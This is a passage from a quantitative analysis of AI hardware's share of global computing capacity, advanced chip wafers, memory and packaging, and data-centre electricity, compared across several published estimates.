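| AI chips | 16 million H100e | 32–67 | 1,979 | 510–1,070 | 31,700 |
| AI's share | | | | 3–18% | 20–57% |

The lowest share in each column combines the low figure for AI with the high figure for everything else, and the highest share does the opposite. The AI chips have a range at 32 bits because newer models have gained much less at that precision than at 8 bits. For instance, Nvidia's B200 is only a little faster than an H100 on ordinary 32-bit units. For servers at 8 bits, the low case doubles the 32-bit speed. The high case assumes that a quarter of server capacity has Intel's AMX unit and gains 32-fold, while the rest gains fourfold.

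Phones are the biggest source of uncertainty. Recent expensive phones contain fast circuits for neural networks, but many phones in use are old or cheap, and the average phone's 8-bit speed could easily be a few times higher or lower than assumed. Without phones, AI's 8-bit share would be 35–70%. If only ordinary servers and AI chips count, it would be 83–96%, in line with CAICT's 86%.

*How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (AI Impacts, 2023) provides a partial check on the 32-bit column. It multiplies each year's spending on GPUs by the computing speed a dollar bought that year and by the fraction of those GPUs likely to be still working. The result is about 4,000 exaFLOP/s, with a range of 1,400 to 7,700. This appears to include the graphics circuits built into phones and PCs. If that capacity doubled by the end of 2025, adding servers would bring the total to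 about 8,600 exaFLOP/s. AI's share would then be 6–12%, in the middle of the table's range.

In the inventory, the world's total capacity at 8 bits, including AI chips, is between 5.5×10^10 and 16×10^10 TOPS, or roughly 6 to 16 times DeLong's guess. Consumer devices could still account for most of it, as DeLong thought, but only under fairly generous assumptions about them. In the low case, AI chips account for more than half of the total.

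The inventory also omits tablets, televisions, cars and the many small chips that Hilbert and López counted. Including them would lower AI's share, but probably by less than the uncertainty about phones.

### Bitcoin miners

A count of every specialised chip would include those used for Bitcoin mining, which compute one function, a hash, over and over. The Bitcoin network was performing roughly 10^21 hashes per second in late 2025, and each hash takes a few thousand simple operations on 32-bit whole numbers. Assuming 4,000 operations per hash, including these chips would add about 4×10^24 operations (4 million exa-operations) per second to the world total.

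Bitcoin miners have at least 25 times the capacity of all the hardware in the table, even at 8 bits. Including them would make the total mainly a measure of Bitcoin mining and reduce AI's share to below 1%. But mining chips can only compute hashes, so their capacity is irrelevant to most reasons for asking about AI's share.

### How the share changes over time

Growth rates are a more reliable guide to how AI's share changes than to how large it is. Let A be AI capacity and N all other capacity. AI's share is A/(A + N), but the ratio A/N is easier to track. If AI capacity grows by a factor a in a year and other capacity by a factor n, the ratio is multiplied by a/n. A ratio r corresponds to a share of r/(1 + r).

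Suppose AI starts with 10% of capacity, so the ratio of AI capacity to all other capacity is 10/90, or 0.11. If AI capacity triples in a year while the rest grows by 30%, the ratio grows by a factor of 3/1.3, or about 2.3, to 0.26. AI's share is then 0.26/1.26, or about 20%. At the same growth rates, the share reaches 37% after two years, 58% after three and 76% after four. It rises fastest around 50% and then levels off, even though AI capacity keeps tripling each year.

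By CAICT's figures, AI capacity in data centres grew about 2.7-fold a year between the end of 2023 and June 2025, while other server and supercomputer capacity grew about 1.16-fold a year, if both sets of figures use the same precision. The ratio of AI to other capacity therefore rose about 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, AI would have passed 90% of the total around the end of 2025, whereas CAICT's blue book forecast this by 2030. Wang (2026), in *World Computing Conference releases ten trends in China's computing development*, reports that Liu Wenqiang of a state research institute also expects AI to exceed 90% in China by 2030. Both dates look late unless AI's growth slows sharply.

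The gap between the growth rates has sometimes been narrower. Gu cites the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, which found that AI capacity in China grew by 74% in 2024 and general-purpose capacity by 21%. At those rates, the ratio of AI to general-purpose capacity grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year.

Applying the formula to the inventory gives a rough figure for the end of 2026. Epoch AI puts the latest annual growth of 8-bit AI capacity at 2.6-fold. If other hardware grew by 25%, the ratio of AI to other capacity roughly doubled during 2026, and AI's 8-bit share rose from 20–57% to 34–73%. A share of about 37%, the middle of the earlier range, would have grown to just over half. Projecting back from the same 37% to the end of 2022, when Epoch AI counted 0.3 million H100e, gives a share of about 2%, or slightly more if older AI chips are included.

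## AI's share of chip production and data-centre electricity

At the end of 2022, AI chips had roughly 2% of the world's 8-bit computing capacity but made up a far smaller share of the chips produced that year. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the high-end chips produced (those made with processes of 7 nanometres or finer) and about 0.00026% of all chips, or one in 385,000.

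The paper credits the method to a separate 2024 work by two of its authors, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. The result of 0.00026% is plausible. The industry ships on the order of a trillion chips a year, most of them small parts such as sensors and power regulators, so that share would be about 2.6 million chips. For comparison, an appendix by de Vries for Greenpeace cites a count of 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs in 2023.

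### What a count of chips can support

Sastry and colleagues use these percentages to address the concern that their own proposals for rules on computing could threaten privacy and concentrate power, especially if the rules covered every computer. But AI chips are a small and distinct group, so the researchers argue that rules aimed at them would leave nearly all chips and nearly all computation unaffected.

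The argument works for chips and their owners. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, so the 16 million H100e probably running at the end of 2025 could form at most about 320 such clusters. The order also covered training runs above 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting that much computing would cost at least $100 million, but that figure is for a run the size of GPT-4's, which is a fifth as large. Their assumptions give about $520 million for a run at the threshold. No ordinary computer user would come near it at either price.

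The paper's argument doesn't work for computation because it relies on a count of chips, which gives an H100 the same weight as the chip in a thermostat. The paper calls AI chips and large data centres "a minute fraction of all computational activity", but AI's share of computing capacity at the end of 2022 was several thousand times its share of that year's chips.

AI's share of the operations actually performed was probably higher still, because AI chips are busy for much more of the day than phones and PCs. Nobody has measured that share, but if AI chips averaged 40% of their peak speed and everything else averaged 2%, AI would have performed 29% of the world's operations in 2022. With the same assumptions and a 37% share of capacity, the figure for the end of 2025 is over 90%. The paper's phrase is defensible if "activity" means separate tasks, such as sending a message or loading a page,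 but not if it means arithmetic.

So a regulator can fairly tell the public that such rules would not cover their devices, but cannot fairly say that the rules would affect only a small share of the world's computing. AI's share of the chip count will also be slow to change, since all 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would be only 0.002% of the trillion chips produced in a single year.

Sastry and colleagues warn that consumer and AI hardware may become harder to separate. They see no fundamental obstacle to training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, although in 2024 they considered training across widely scattered machines technically infeasible. Some dangerous models may also need little computing. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. A rule narrow enough to spare consumers would not cover that kind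 of work, which they accept would need other policies.

### Wafers, memory and packaging

Factories make chips on wafers, so measuring production in wafers gives large chips more weight. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometres) in 2025. They also used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by value, and over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor.

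Much of the difference between AI's 12% share of wafers and its under 1% share of high-end chips is due to chip size. A wafer yields dozens of AI processors but several hundred phone processors. Some of the difference is also due to the large growth in AI chip production between 2022 and 2025.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of wafers from the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Adding other manufacturers brings the worldwide total to about 445,000. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's shipments at 385,000, so Epoch AI's estimate is probably close.

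Epoch AI estimates AI's wafer use from chip sales, plus the chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet sold. It uses the chips' size and the fraction that fail in manufacturing to calculate how many wafers they needed, and allows for the weeks between making a component and selling the finished chip.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a wafer share of about 11% for 2024 and 2025, close to the other estimate, but a packaging share of 80–85%, compared with over 90% in the other estimate. Timing explains most of this gap. The four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, and their share fell as TSMC added capacity. The higher figure covers roughly November 2024 to November 2025, which includes those months. If the designers used 98% of the capacity until March and 83% after that, their average would be 88%. The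 two estimates also make different assumptions about delays and unfinished chips, which could explain the rest of the gap.

The memory and packaging shares are a poor guide to AI's share of computing, because factories make both almost exclusively for AI. Much of what the four designers don't buy goes into other companies' AI chips. Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, just before US export controls closed off that market.

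The wafer share is more useful, since phones, PCs and AI chips compete for the same wafers. It also gives a rough check on AI's share of new computing capacity. The four designers used about 400,000 wafers, and AI chip sales in 2025 came to about 13 million H100e, which works out to roughly 64,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second per wafer. A wafer of 500 new phone processors, at an assumed 35 trillion operations per second each, would supply 17,500 trillion operations per second. If all the other wafers had become such phone processors, AI would have had about a third of the new capacity from 12% of the wafers. Its actual share was probably higher, because many of the other wafers became chips with much slower 8-bit arithmetic.

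The 12% also leaves out some of AI's indirect demand. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts only the AI chips, not the ordinary processors and network switches installed around them.

The difference between logic wafers and memory matters more for forecasting than AI's share of either. Epoch AI judges that AI chip designers could have obtained more logic wafers in 2025 by outbidding other customers. They couldn't do the same for memory, because they were already buying nearly all of it. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027.

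AI chip makers have less room to outbid other buyers for wafers as they move to 3 nanometres, the process that Nvidia's Rubin will use. The world produced about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, so AI's 400,000 wafers would have been 28% of them. Epoch AI expects AI to take a growing share of advanced wafers and to be more seriously limited by their supply, though its component data stops at the end of 2025.

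### From packaging to electricity

AI's electricity use can also be estimated from chip-packaging capacity. Almost every AI chip with HBM passes through TSMC's packaging lines, so the capacity of those lines limits how many can be made. In a 2025 study in *Joule*, Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam used packaging capacity to estimate the number of AI chips, and then how much power they draw.

VU Amsterdam's *AI rapidly on its way to becoming the largest energy consumer* (2025) puts the power demand of the AI chips made in 2023 and 2024 at 3 to 5.2 gigawatts, or up to 9.4 gigawatts with complete servers and cooling. w.media's *Measuring AI’s power appetite ‘bottom-up’* reports the full range as 5.3 to 9.4 gigawatts, assuming 65% utilisation and adding a fifth to the computing equipment's power for cooling and other overheads.

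In a later article, *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, de Vries-Gao (2025) estimates that AI used 20% of data-centre power at the end of 2024. This is the top of his range for AI's power demand divided by 47.4 gigawatts, the average demand of all data centres that year, excluding cryptocurrency mining. The bottom of the range gives 11%.

De Vries-Gao also projected that AI could draw 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. That would be about 38% of data-centre demand, which averaged about 55 gigawatts in 2025 and had probably reached around 60 by the end of the year. De Vries-Gao's own figure, almost half, is higher because it divides AI's power at the end of 2025 by the total for 2024.

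The figure of 23 gigawatts looks too high. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for about 1.74 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 23 gigawatts would supply 21 million H100e at full load, slightly more than chip designers had sold by then. The 16 million that were probably running would draw about 17.5 gigawatts at full load, or 29% of the 60 gigawatts, and about 11.4 gigawatts at 65% load, or 19%.

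### Agency estimates

The International Energy Agency (IEA) bases its model on server shipments. According to de Vries-Gao, the IEA estimated that AI used 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024. That figure seems to cover only accelerated servers, which contain AI chips or similar processors, and to exclude the electricity used to cool them. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that electricity use by accelerated servers will grow 30% a year and account for almost half of the 530 terawatt-hour (TWh) increase in data-centre electricity use by 2030. These projections imply that accelerated servers used about 65 TWh in 2024, or 16% of the data-centre total of 415 TWh.

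Servers of all kinds use about 60% of a data centre's electricity, and most of the rest goes to cooling, storage and networking. If accelerated servers account for a proportional part of this overhead, their share of electricity use rises from 15% to 25%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because AI chips tend to be in newer data centres with more efficient cooling.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that AI servers used a little over 40 of the 176 TWh that US data centres consumed in 2023, or about 23%. This is higher than the world's share, as one would expect given how much AI hardware is in the United States.

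The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, uses a broader category, the AI-focused data centre. It puts electricity use by all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, with use by AI-focused centres up 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030. Kauf's presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), shows use by AI-focused centres tripling over those five years and use by conventional centres rising by 40%.

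Together these figures determine the size of the AI-focused part. If it used *a* TWh in 2025, then 3*a* + 1.4(485 − *a*) = 950, so *a* is about 169, or 35% of the 2025 total. Working back from 50% growth gives a share of 27% for 2024, and the forecast implies 53% for 2030.

An AI-focused centre may also contain ordinary servers and do work unrelated to AI, and some AI chips are in conventional centres. The first effect is probably larger, because 169 TWh over 2025 is an average of 19 gigawatts, which seems to be more than the chips in Epoch AI's count could draw even at the end of the year.

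The table gives the estimates in order of date. Several of the shares are new calculations from the figures above.

| Date | What the estimate covers | Share of data-centre electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI servers in the United States, without cooling | 23% |
| 2024 | Accelerated servers worldwide, without cooling | 15% |
| 2024 | AI-focused data centres | 27% |
| End of 2024 | AI chips made in 2023 and 2024, with servers and cooling | 11–20% |
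| 2025 | AI-focused data centres | 35% |
| End of 2025 | AI chips probably running, with servers and cooling | 19–29% |
| End of 2025 | De Vries-Gao's projection of 23 gigawatts | 38–49% |
| 2030 (forecast) | AI-focused data centres | 53% |

AI seems most likely to have accounted for between a fifth and a third of data-centre electricity use at the end of 2025. The estimate of "almost half" looks too high, because that share of 60 gigawatts would be about 29 gigawatts, enough to run about 26 million H100 equivalents at full load, and chip designers had sold only about 20 million. Data centres use only a little over 1.5% of the world's electricity, so AI uses around half a per cent.

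### What Google disclosed

Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much electricity their AI hardware uses. De Vries-Gao checked 11 large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and found that none reports AI's electricity use.

In 2022 Google reported that machine learning had taken 10 to 15% of its energy use in each year from 2019 to 2021, about 60% of it for inference. Unlike chip counts, these figures measure AI work directly. But according to VU Amsterdam, Google has not updated them, and the company later wrote that the distinction between AI and other workloads was not meaningful. That is a fair point about a search engine that uses AI in every query, but Google could still report how much electricity its TPUs use.

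The old percentage is almost certainly out of date. Google had roughly 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025. At 1.1 kilowatts each, they would use 33 TWh a year at full load, slightly more than the 32 TWh the whole company used in 2024. Even if TPUs need only half as much power per H100e, AI's share of Google's electricity use must now be several times what it was in 2021.

Inference's share of AI's electricity use has probably also grown beyond 60% across the industry. *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, quotes the IEA's 2026 report as finding that the balance had "shifted decisively from training to inference".

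### Why a share of watts is not a share of operations

AI chips do far more arithmetic per watt than ordinary processors, so AI's share of electricity understates its share of operations. Suppose H100s draw a third of the power that goes to processors in a data centre, and 56-core Intel processors draw the rest. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 700 watts. One of the Intel processors performs about 29 trillion on an assumed 350 watts, or 229 trillion with its AMX matrix unit. At these rates, the H100s would perform about 94% of the operations, or 68% if the Intel processors used AMX.

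With a third of the power, the H100s have about 95% of the 8-bit capacity, or 68% if the Intel processors use AMX. They have 70% of the 32-bit capacity when using their ordinary units. These are also their shares of the operations performed if both kinds of chip run at the same fraction of their peak speed.

The two shares also change at different rates. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by half in 2025, while cumulative sales of AI capacity nearly tripled. Part of the gap arises because the electricity figure is a yearly total and the sales figure is a year-end stock, and because some of the chips sold had not yet been installed. Newer chips also use electricity more efficiently. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed and draws around 1,000 watts, so it performs about 75% more operations for the same electricity.
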